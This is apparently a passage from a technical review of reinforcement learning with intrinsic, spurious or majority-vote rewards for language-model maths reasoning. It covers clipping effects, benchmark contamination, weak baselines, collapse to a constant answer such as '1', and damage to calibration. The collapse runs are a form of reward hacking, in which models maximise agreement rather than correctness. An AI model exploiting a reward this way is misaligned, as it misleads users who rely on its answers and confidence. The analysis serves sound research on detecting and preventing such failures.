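Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with informative rewards but not with incorrect or random ones. Shao and colleagues also reran TTRL and found that it worked on Qwen models but often failed to improve others. This conflicts with Zuo and colleagues' finding that TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by 15 points. The two groups measured different starting scores for this model, 36.8% and 48.6%, so differences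 in prompts or scoring may explain some of the disagreement.

#### The habit of writing code

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote the supposed output itself. Responses with code were 60.9% accurate and the others about 28%. (The paper also gives 35% for the others, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Within about 15 steps, training with most of the rewards raised the share of responses with code to around 90%. With random rewards, the share rose more gradually and eventually reached 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from plain language to code.

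Two interventions suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in code caused some of the gain. Making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without Python, it stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding matches to incorrect labels still helped under the same restriction, so code can't explain the whole gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, and that a response needs a readable final answer to match any label. They also mention that training may reduce repetition.

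The more accurate method differs between models. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, was less accurate when it wrote code, and nearly all of its improvement came from questions where it stopped writing code. In each case, training made the model use the better of its existing methods more often.

Training with correct answers may also work largely this way. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training with verifiable rewards changes which outputs a model produces rather than how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

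#### How a coin toss can train a model

With random rewards, correct and incorrect responses both have an expected advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent improvement to GRPO's clipping, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. At that setting, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can never reach it because the limit would be 1.08. Clipping therefore blocks increases more often for unlikely tokens, which shifts the model towards what it already tends to write.

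When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer improved the model consistently over 650 steps, and individual runs rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in the much simpler problem of choosing between two equally good actions. GRPO came to favour whichever action the starting policy preferred, while REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method, behaved as expected. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* explains the gains from random rewards mainly by clipping, whereas the original abstract left the mechanism to future work.

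Not everyone accepts this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, describes a rival explanation based on model strength, which holds that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal and that gains also occur outside the Qwen family. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

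Clipping also can't explain every gain from intrinsic rewards. In their default runs, He and colleagues made only one update per batch of rollouts, so the policy had not changed since sampling and there was nothing to clip. Early in those runs, the majority-vote reward still matched training with correct answers.

Later experiments have weakened the idea that only Qwen models respond to uninformative rewards. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, but not on the other tasks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 model on meaningless strings of tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the string, and the same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt can apparently bring out a useful behaviour that random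 updates then reinforce. Whether this happens seems to depend more on how well the model and task match than on who made the model.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A model may also do well on a benchmark because it saw the problems during its original training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asking for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

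When the study repeated the spurious-reward experiments, random and incorrect rewards again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

If this is right, agreement on a contaminated benchmark can reflect memory. Suppose the model half-remembers an answer and gives it in 30% of its samples, while its wrong answers are spread over many other numbers. The remembered answer wins the vote, and TTRL trains the model to give it more often. The score rises, as sharpening predicts, but the engineer learns little about how the method would work on new problems.

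A model that can reproduce a question may not remember its answer, and contamination doesn't explain all of the results. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce few of the MATH-500 questions, but its instruction-tuned version still gained 15 points on the benchmark with TTRL. Contamination also can't easily explain why telling Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use Python helped so much, unless writing code also helps it recall answers. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which suggests it was using a familiar method rather than recalling a stored answer. But it stopped using code when they rewrote the problems around a different story.

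The contamination and the model's use of code may have a common source. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model's original training data included many worked solutions with code. Such data could teach it both the wording of well-known problems and a reliable way to solve similar ones.

### Answer format and weak baselines

Another possible explanation for the gains is that the model learns to give its answer in a form the scoring program can read. According to He and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the early gains from intrinsic rewards to learning the correct output format, and the later decline to the loss of high-entropy transitional words that support reasoning.

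He and colleagues object that entropy can't predict which models will do well. In their experiments, base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned versions but had lower reward accuracy and collapsed sooner. This counts against entropy as a general measure of reasoning ability, but it doesn't contradict the claim about format, because a base model that hasn't learned to follow instructions has the most to gain from learning where to put its answer.

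Several results support the format explanation. Shao and colleagues' format reward produced nearly half the gain of rewarding correct answers, and Prabhudesai and colleagues' format reward produced about half the gain of RENT. Some of TTRL's gain on the easiest MATH-500 problems may also have come from the model finishing its responses within the length limit.

The scoring program can change a result. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much improvement on unfamiliar tasks is only a change of answer format, describes an extra step in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct choice is a letter from A to E and the usual procedure doesn't find a letter, the code looks for one in the text. A program without this step could mark a response wrong that this code marks correct.

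Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence as a reward. They compared the scores these papers reported for their starting models with those in Qwen's official reports and in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which evaluated many models in a standardised way. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting model's accuracy. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the starting model's score under a proper evaluation.

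They list ordinary causes, including unsuitable sampling temperatures, short limits on response length, missing examples in the prompt and poor extraction of answers. They acknowledge that some comparisons aren't entirely fair, because Qwen's official tests included worked examples in the prompt and some of the papers' tests did not. But adding examples takes almost no effort, and a method said to improve reasoning should at least outperform that.

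Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, adding irrelevant filler text to the default prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the model also did much better without its official chat template, the standard markup around a question. The apparent gains from training mostly brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without the template.

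Shao and colleagues reply that their findings hold across prompts, even though the starting score varies. A better baseline also doesn't remove every gain. With the filler prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B would score about 69% on MATH-500, while Zuo and colleagues reached 83.4% with TTRL. The remaining gain of about 14 points is less than half of the 37 points Zuo and colleagues reported, though it is only a rough estimate because the two evaluations differ in other ways.

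### Controls for a convincing result

The fairest baseline is the starting model with the most suitable prompt and template, a few worked examples, and enough space to finish its responses. Researchers should choose these settings on separate questions, then use the same program, number of samples, and length limit to score the model before and after training.

Training runs with random and format-only rewards can serve as controls if they use the same model, questions and number of updates as the main run. Only the gain beyond these runs is evidence that rewarding agreement or certainty helped. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran both controls, but they tested random rewards on only one model. For TTRL, the most informative control would use wrong labels that the model is likely to produce, as Shao and colleagues' incorrect reward does. Each run needs several repetitions with different random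 seeds because small exams give noisy results. On AIME, the 10-point gain from random rewards is only three problems.

The questions should be newer than the model or freshly generated, and the models should come from several families. AIME 2025 was newer than the models that Shao and colleagues tested, but it is too old for testing models trained after its publication.

None of these controls distinguishes sharpening from new ability. To tell them apart, researchers would need to track each question separately and record the distribution of the starting model's answers over a thousand or more samples. If the correct answer goes from being the second most common to the most common, the gain is sharpening, helped by training on other questions. If the correct answer never appeared in the initial samples but became common after training, that would be much better evidence of new ability.

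## How optimising agreement ends in collapse

According to the sharpening theorem, each question should end up with its own initial majority answer, but in some longer runs the model has ended up giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, argue that this is a natural result of the majority reward. The reward depends only on whether the rollouts for a question agree with each other, so a model that ignores the question and always answers "1" gets the maximum reward.

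A model also earns the maximum reward if it solves all forty of the engineer's problems every time, or if it repeats a different wrong answer to each. Once the rollouts agree on every problem, the updates are zero, so training no longer moves the model from one of these states to another. The argument therefore shows that a constant answer can earn the maximum reward, but not that training will lead to one. That depends on which kind of agreement is easiest for the model to learn.

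### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues call their method Self-Rewarded Training. It uses the same 0-or-1 majority reward as TTRL but replaces GRPO with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same question. In most runs they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 problems per update and 32 rollouts per problem. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past AIME exams, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection of competition problems. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

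After training on the MATH or AIME problems, the model was about as accurate as one trained with the correct answers. On DAPO, its accuracy roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 updates at about three quarters of the final accuracy of the run with correct answers. Then it fell sharply, while the run with correct answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the majority reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The run included a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.001 was evidently too small to prevent the collapse.

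After 1,200 updates the model answered "1" to every problem. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Shafayat and colleagues describe the text before the answer as essentially random, with very high entropy. In the majority-vote runs of He and colleagues, by contrast, entropy fell faster than in training with correct answers. An engineer who watched only token entropy would therefore not know whether to worry about a rise or a fall.

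At 16 problems per update, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 updates, so the decline began before the model had seen the whole set once. Repeated training on the same wrong labels can't explain it. Whatever the model learned from earlier problems must have carried over to new ones.

The easier MATH problems also led to collapse, but only after more than two passes. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed on DAPO too, but stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME problems.

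The failures that Zuo and colleagues describe for TTRL look different, since entropy stayed high and the runs never stabilised. Their training sets were also much smaller, with at most 500 problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained and tested on the same 30 problems from AIME 2024, accuracy rose, then levelled off without collapsing. By the end, for nearly every problem, the model gave the same answer in all its rollouts. They suggest that this agreement stopped the updates, whereas a large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the rollouts differ.

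Shafayat and colleagues compared a majority vote of 32 samples before and after training, and found a small improvement at test time that was larger on bigger test sets.

### Early stopping, fixed labels and easier problems

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Accuracy on the different test sets peaked at nearly the same update, so any of them could have shown when to stop. Holding out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was also enough. But measuring accuracy requires correct answers, which the engineer doesn't have.

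Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking the majority answers from the original model once and using them as labels throughout training. A constant answer then earns a reward only on questions with that label. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Fixed labels don't always prevent collapse, though. In the fixed-label run of He and colleagues described earlier, accuracy on other problems fell to zero.

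Their third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. They chose these either by the original model's accuracy or by the share of its rollouts that gave the majority answer. Only the first method requires an answer key. The model didn't collapse in three passes over either subset, about as many updates as one pass through the full set. Its accuracy became comparable to that of a model trained with correct answers on all of DAPO. The same subsets also prevented collapse in Qwen3-14B-Base.

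On the easy problems, agreement quickly rose to nearly 1, then settled at around 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this left too little disagreement for the model to learn to exploit the reward, but acknowledge that longer training could still end in collapse. The filter would also leave out the engineer's hardest problems, which are probably the ones she most wants help with.

### Collapse under different settings

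To test whether poorly chosen settings caused the collapse, He and colleagues varied four of them while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with the majority reward. In the default run, accuracy at first matched or exceeded what training with correct answers achieved. Later, the majority reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

- **Updates per batch.** The program samples rollouts for 64 problems and can then make one update or several smaller ones. With several, the later updates use rollouts and rewards from a model that has already changed. One update per batch was the most stable choice. With a separate update for each problem, the model collapsed within 20 steps.
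- **Rollouts per problem.** With 32 rollouts the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted for a full pass, which is only about 270 steps.
- **Temperature.** At 0.6 and 0.8 the labels soon became unreliable. At 1.2 the decline came later, but peak accuracy was lower than at 1.0.
- **KL penalty.** As reported earlier, this delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

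The result for rollouts is surprising because a larger vote is less affected by chance. He et al. suggest that a larger vote also pushes the model harder towards the majority answer. More reliable voting can therefore make the model commit to its answers sooner without making them more accurate.

Combining the most stable settings delayed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through DAPO. He and colleagues conclude that the settings determine when a model collapses, but not whether it does. Their evidence doesn't quite support such a general claim, because they report that "nearly all" settings degraded, not all of them. Runs with self-certainty as the reward stayed stable at every number of rollouts they tried, although accuracy improved little. One fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout training on the majority reward.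 These runs might have collapsed with more training, but nobody has shown that they would.

### Smaller sets of problems

He and colleagues then trained the 1.7B model for 600 updates on each of six random subsets of DAPO, containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the majority reward rose while correctness fell. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and all three 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did. The experiment doesn't show where between 128 and 512 problems the change occurs.

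They attribute the difference to how much the model has to change. With few problems, it can learn each answer as an isolated fact without changing its general behaviour. They report a KL divergence from the original model of 0.057 after 600 updates on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. (These are presumably averages per token, since making a whole response this much more predictable would require a larger divergence.) A factor of two seems small for the difference between a stable model and a collapsed one, so the direction of the change may matter more than its size.

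Because every run had the same number of updates, the model also repeated the smaller sets far more often. Each update used 32 problems, so the model went through the smallest set 600 times and the largest only slightly more than once. On the smallest set the rollouts soon agreed on nearly every problem, so most of the remaining updates must have been close to zero. Shafayat and colleagues explain their stable run on AIME the same way.

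He et al. compared training the 1.7B model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the same number as the engineer has, with training it on the full DAPO set, using 40 problems per update in both cases. Training on AMC produced lasting gains in accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024, while training on DAPO led to the usual rise and fall.

### What 600 updates can show about safety

The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one He and colleagues gave in an April 2026 talk, where they called test-time training "a safe and practical application" of intrinsic rewards.

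The runs made 600 passes through 32 problems, a severe test compared with the 10 to 80 episodes for which Zuo and colleagues ran TTRL. A sudden collapse to one constant answer is therefore unlikely for this model on sets of that size.

Larger models may behave differently. In other runs on the full DAPO set, He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B model, and that an 8B version of OctoThinker, a mathematics model based on Llama, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3B version. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy rewards. Their comparison of training-set sizes used only the 1.7B model, but two other runs are somewhat reassuring about Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are the AIME run by Shafayat and colleagues and a TTRL run by He and colleagues on a single small exam. The TTRL run ended well above the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote.

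The more serious problem is that He et al. judge safety by scores on other exams. Because those scores rose in the run described earlier, on 32 problems with mostly wrong majority answers, He et al. treat it as evidence that small sets are safe even in an extreme case. But the model also became more and more consistent in its wrong answers to the 32 problems. If these had been the engineer's own questions, she would have ended up with a model that answered them wrongly more consistently, even though it did better on other exams.

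Wang and colleagues' run on the 30 AIME 2025 questions failed this way, with near-total agreement on wrong answers. Using a small set of questions may stop damage from spreading to other questions, but it can't correct a wrong majority vote.

These experiments also adapt a model once, to a fixed set. A service that adapted the same weights to each customer's forty questions in turn, without restoring the original weights each time, would soon have trained on thousands of different problems. It might then resemble the DAPO runs more than the AMC run.

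### Time to collapse as a measure of a model

He et al. found that models differ widely in how long they can train before collapsing. On DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B's reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by about step 200. They propose using this difference to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses correct answers. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy under the majority reward falls below 1%. By then, nearly all rollouts must agree and nearly all the labels must be wrong.

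They tested it on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The models that took longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 from training with correct answers. The measure predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common estimate of how much a model could improve. It's also less vulnerable to guessing on multiple-choice questions, where at least one of 256 guesses will almost certainly be right.

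The test takes fairly little compute because it can use settings that make models collapse quickly. With one problem per update, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He et al. estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with correct answers.

These numbers fall into two groups, with three models below 25 steps and four above 110. Much of the correlation could therefore come from separating weak candidates from strong ones, which is useful but easier than ranking the strong ones. He and colleagues also describe the measure as needing no correct answers, which is true of the training but not of measuring reward accuracy.

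### Why the number of problems might matter

The sharpening theorem treats each question separately, so it can't explain why 512 problems should be more dangerous than 128. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes that the danger comes from parameters that affect every question at once. Such a parameter might raise the probability of a particular number, or of short answers, regardless of the question.

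Ding's model has N questions, each with two possible answers, + and −. If p is the probability of answering + to a question, its logit is z = ln[p / (1 − p)], which is positive when the model leans towards + and negative when it leans towards −. For question i,

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ affects only that question, v affects all of them, and λ sets the strength of the shared effect. With three rollouts per vote and a plain policy-gradient update, the average push on a question's logit is proportional to

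F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

For each question, the push is always towards the answer that already has the larger share. It is 0.058 at z = 0.5, where that share is 62%. It peaks at F* = 0.096 when z = 1.32 and the share is 79%, then shrinks as the share approaches 100%.

Suppose half the questions lean towards + with z = 0.5 and the other half lean towards − with z = −0.5, so their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. If chance then raises every logit by 0.1, the first half moves to z = 0.6 and pushes towards + with a strength of 0.067, while the second half moves to z = −0.4 and pushes towards − with a strength of 0.047. The shared parameter therefore moves further towards +, which widens the gap between the two strengths.

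If the questions start at 2 and −2 instead, the same shift produces an upward push of 0.076 and a downward push of 0.084, so the shift shrinks. A shared bias therefore grows while the model is undecided on most questions and shrinks once it is confident.

The outcome depends on how long the questions stay undecided. The parameter uᵢ learns only from question i, which supplies 1/N of the training signal, while v learns from every question. Adding questions slows each individual decision but doesn't slow the growth of the shared bias. If a is the typical distance of the logits from zero, w is the shared shift and η is the step size, then

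da/dt = (η/N) · F(a) and dw/dt = η · λ² · F′(a) · w

where F′ is the slope of F. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

d(ln w)/da = λ²N · F′(a) / F(a)

Integrating from the starting value of a up to 1.32, where the growth stops, shows that ln w increases by λ²N · ln[F*/F(a)]. If random sampling starts the shift at a small size δ, it reaches a size of about 1, enough to reverse the questions that lean the other way, when the number of questions is

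N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

With λ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a = 0.5, the numerator is ln 100, or 4.61. The logarithm in the denominator is ln(0.0962/0.0576), or 0.514, so N_c is 4.61 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 900 questions. With a = 1, the logarithm in the denominator is only 0.057 and N_c rises to about 8,000. A moderate increase in initial confidence, from a 62% share for the favoured answer to 73%, makes the threshold about nine times as high.

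Ding also simulated this model with actual sampling and voting. The table compares the formula at δ = 0.01 with the number of questions at which half of the simulated runs had collapsed. All rows use λ = 0.1.

| Starting a | Share of the favoured answer | N_c from the formula | N_c in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 54% | 280 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 900 | 536 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 8,000 | – |
| 1.1 | 75% | 18,000 | 8,740 |

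The formula follows the trend, but its values are one and a half to two times too high. This is partly because δ is a guess and partly because the derivation ignores constants of order one. In the simulated runs the initial majority was right on 80% of the questions. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, every question ended with the same answer, accuracy fell to 50% and the majority reward rose to 0.999. When all questions started beyond 1.32, no answers changed, even in runs ten times as long.

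The theory fits several results from language models. In experiments by He and colleagues, base models, which are usually less certain at the start, collapsed sooner than fine-tuned ones. The 5,800 easy DAPO problems, on which the model already had strong majorities, didn't cause collapse even though they numbered far more than 512. Ding recommends starting with problems the model is already confident about for this reason, but did not test the advice.

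The effect of extra rollouts seems to conflict with the theory. In Ding's simulations of GRPO, going from three rollouts per question to 16 raised the threshold from 548 questions to 1,557, whereas He and colleagues found that more rollouts brought collapse sooner. Both can be true because a larger vote also pushes the model harder at each step, so a model trained on 17,000 problems, presumably far above any threshold, would collapse faster.

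The fit with the dataset-size experiment is weak evidence, because λ can be chosen to match it. At a = 0.5, the simulations imply a threshold of about 128 questions for λ = 0.2 and 512 for λ = 0.1, so any λ between these two values would reproduce the result. Ding did not measure λ in a pretrained language model or test the theory on one. Questions with only two answers also differ greatly from competition mathematics, although simulations with up to six answers behaved similarly.

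### Tests on a small network

Ding tested the theory on a very small two-layer Transformer, the type of network used for language models. It had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct answers, different versions were between 82% and 92% accurate. Ding then trained them on majority votes of three samples, in 924 runs that varied the network, its temperature and the number of problems.

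One version did not collapse in any of six runs with 16 problems, but collapsed in all six runs with 512 or more. In the collapsed runs, the model gave the same answer to every input, and accuracy on new problems fell to about 50%. Raising the temperature, which made the starting model less certain, also made collapse more common.

To test the cause, Ding built a version that couldn't shift all its answers in the same direction. Its output was the difference between the network's scores for the original digits and for the same digits with the two halves swapped, so any constant bias cancelled out. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes collapse in this network, because the intervention changed little else.

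Predicting which runs would collapse was harder. Before any training on votes, Ding measured how strongly a training step on one problem changed the outputs on others, and put these measurements into the simulation. The simulation then predicted whether most runs would collapse for each combination of network and number of problems. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse.

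The predictions were better at ranking runs by risk than at estimating how often they would collapse. When a run that collapsed was paired with one that didn't, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk about 87% of the time. But the average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, while 71% of the runs collapsed. One network started so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding acknowledges the poor calibration and attributes part of it to training, which changes how strongly the problems affect each other. A favourable measurement on the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee stable training.

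### Rewarding variety across questions

If collapse means giving every question the same answer, one could reward the model for giving different answers to different questions. Ding adds a bonus to the training objective,

β · H(p̄), with H(p̄) = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the average probability of + over all the questions in a batch and β is the weight of the bonus. The entropy H is highest when p̄ is ½. The model can still become certain about each question, as long as its answers are evenly split between + and − across the batch. This differs from a bonus for uncertainty on individual questions, which would work directly against the majority reward.

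According to the theory, a weight above ½ always shrinks the shared bias. With up to 8,192 questions, no simulated run with a weight of at least ½ collapsed, and accuracy stayed where it would have been without the shared bias. The bonus relies on the correct answers being evenly split, so it would push the model towards errors on an exam where 90% of the correct answers were +.

On the version that Ding tested, seven of the small Transformer's eight runs without the bonus ended with nearly the same answer to every question. With a bonus weight of ½ or more, none of 24 runs did. Accuracy on new problems still fell to about 50%, even though the correct answers were evenly split. The network had become confident in an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs into two groups of similar size and had little to do with their sums.

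Ding counts these runs as prevented collapses because the answers were balanced. But they did collapse by the more general definition, which is high agreement with a sharp fall in accuracy. Ding explains that a network has many shared directions. Some push all the answers towards +, while others push half of them towards + and half towards −, in a split unrelated to the task. The bonus suppresses only the first kind, and the strongest of the others then grows in its place.

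This also limits what the engineer could learn by counting the different answers her model gives to the forty problems. If nearly all of them are "1", she can tell without an answer key that something has gone wrong. But a varied list of confident answers wouldn't show that the model is working, because the output of Ding's network also looked healthy when it was no better than guessing.

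## Effects on calibration, refusals and open-ended writing

The engineer has no answer key, but she could check some of her adapted model's answers by hand. She might choose which ones to check based on the model's confidence, for example the share of rollouts that give the majority answer. Training on agreement or certainty directly raises this confidence, whether or not the answers improve. This training can also change how a model handles harmful requests and how it writes, which exam scores don't measure.

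### Confidence as a warning sign

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for instance, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers with similar confidence into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

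where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose that before training, 20 of the engineer's majority answers each appear in 90% of the rollouts for their question, and 16 of these answers are right. The other 20 each appear in 60%, and 10 are right. Confidence is 10 points too high in both bins, so the ECE is 10 points. If she checked the 20 answers with lower confidence, she would find 10 of the 14 errors.

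If training produces full agreement on every problem without changing any majority answer, all 40 answers have a confidence of 100%. Only 26 of them (65%) are right, so the ECE is 35 points. Because the confidences are all the same, they give her no reason to check one answer before another, and checking 20 at random would uncover about seven errors.

Training has damaged both the level of confidence and the ranking of answers by confidence. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.5, which is no better than chance. The engineer could fix the level by scaling all the confidences down, but no rescaling can separate answers with the same confidence.

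### Measurements before and after training

In the appendix to *TTCL*, a paper on calibration, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested three models released with an earlier paper and trained on competition problems with self-certainty, entropy or majority voting as the reward. They measured confidence in a response as the average probability of its tokens. The table gives accuracy, confidence and ECE for two of the models, in percent or percentage points.

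| Model and reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 60.6 / 91.1 / 30.5 | 13.8 / 91.1 / 77.3 |
| self-certainty | 83.2 / 96.4 / 13.2 | 20.0 / 95.0 / 75.0 |
| entropy | 79.0 / 96.7 / 17.7 | 14.2 / 96.0 / 81.8 |
| majority vote | 78.2 / 96.2 / 18.0 | 12.1 / 94.3 / 82.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, untrained | 35.2 / 86.6 / 51.4 | 6.7 / 83.2 / 76.6 |
| self-certainty | 47.0 / 89.8 / 42.8 | 6.7 / 87.4 / 80.7 |
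| entropy | 31.0 / 89.9 / 58.9 | 5.0 / 86.5 / 81.5 |
| majority vote | 42.0 / 89.0 / 47.0 | 7.5 / 85.6 / 78.1 |

Across the three models and five exams, confidence rose in 44 of 45 comparisons. ECE fell in only 16, and accuracy rose in all 16. With the majority reward, for example, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 17.6 points of accuracy on MATH-500 and 5.1 points of confidence, so its ECE fell by 12.5 points. The model became better calibrated only because its accuracy, which had been lower than its confidence, rose faster. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a paper on training with verifiable rewards, warns that ECE can fall trivially in this way.

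The untrained models' high ECE is partly due to the test defining confidence as average token probability, which reflects how predictable the text is. The changes in ECE after training are more informative than the ECE values themselves, but they don't show whether the models could still rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones after a simpler kind of self-training, fine-tuning a model on its own answers without any reward. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy (57.3% to 56.7%) and AUROC (0.711 to 0.704) barely changed. But accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, which are the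 answers a user would be least likely to check.

They also show that training on one's own samples need not make a model more confident. If the samples come from the model's full distribution, the expected update is

Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. In their experiment, the model became more certain because it trained on each answer twice and because the sampling method left out unlikely tokens. When they removed both causes, in a single run, its entropy stayed flat. An intrinsic reward puts a factor r(y) inside the sum, so the terms no longer cancel and the model moves towards the rewarded responses. With such a reward, increasing confidence is part of the objective.

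The level of confidence is fairly easy to correct. Sumit and colleagues calibrated the starting model once with labelled questions. After each round, they rescaled the new model's confidence until its average entropy matched that of the calibrated starting model. For all but one of the training variants, this gave an ECE within one point of that from recalibrating with labels. The method suits a model whose accuracy hasn't changed. After a TTRL run that raises accuracy from 47% to 83%, the model should be more confident, and matching its original entropy would probably make it underconfident.

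*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that one intrinsic reward improved calibration without a loss of accuracy on school arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The method, RLSF, rewards a large gap between the two most likely answer tokens. The paper's tests include GSM8K and the easy half of a science exam, where capable models are usually right, so higher confidence does less harm than on AIME. This may explain part of the difference.

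### Rewarding confidence for being accurate

With an answer key, it is possible to train a model to state its confidence honestly. A method called RLCR asks the model to end each response with a confidence c between 0 and 1, and uses the reward

r = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The penalty is smallest on average when c equals the probability of being correct. If z instead records whether the answer matches the majority, the best c is the probability of agreeing with the majority, which training itself drives towards 1. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, the ECE was still 59.5 points, compared with 73.9 for the untrained model.

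Test-time calibration learning (TTCL) trains the model to state a confidence equal to the share of rollouts that gave the same answer. If five of eight rollouts end in 12, two in 7 and one in 30, the target confidence is 62.5% for 12, 25% for 7 and 12.5% for 30. The majority reward updates only the reasoning and the answer, while the calibration reward updates only the tokens that state the confidence.

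This isn't enough if the vote shares come from the current model, because the most common answer's share rises as the rollouts converge. Zhang and colleagues show four AIME questions on which the rollouts converged on a wrong answer while the stated confidence approached 100%. They therefore keep a separate record of each question's vote shares, which starts at the untrained model's shares and moves 1% of the way towards the new shares after each pass. After ten passes, the original shares would still have about 90% of the weight, so the stated confidence mostly reflects how often the model gave that answer before training made it more consistent.

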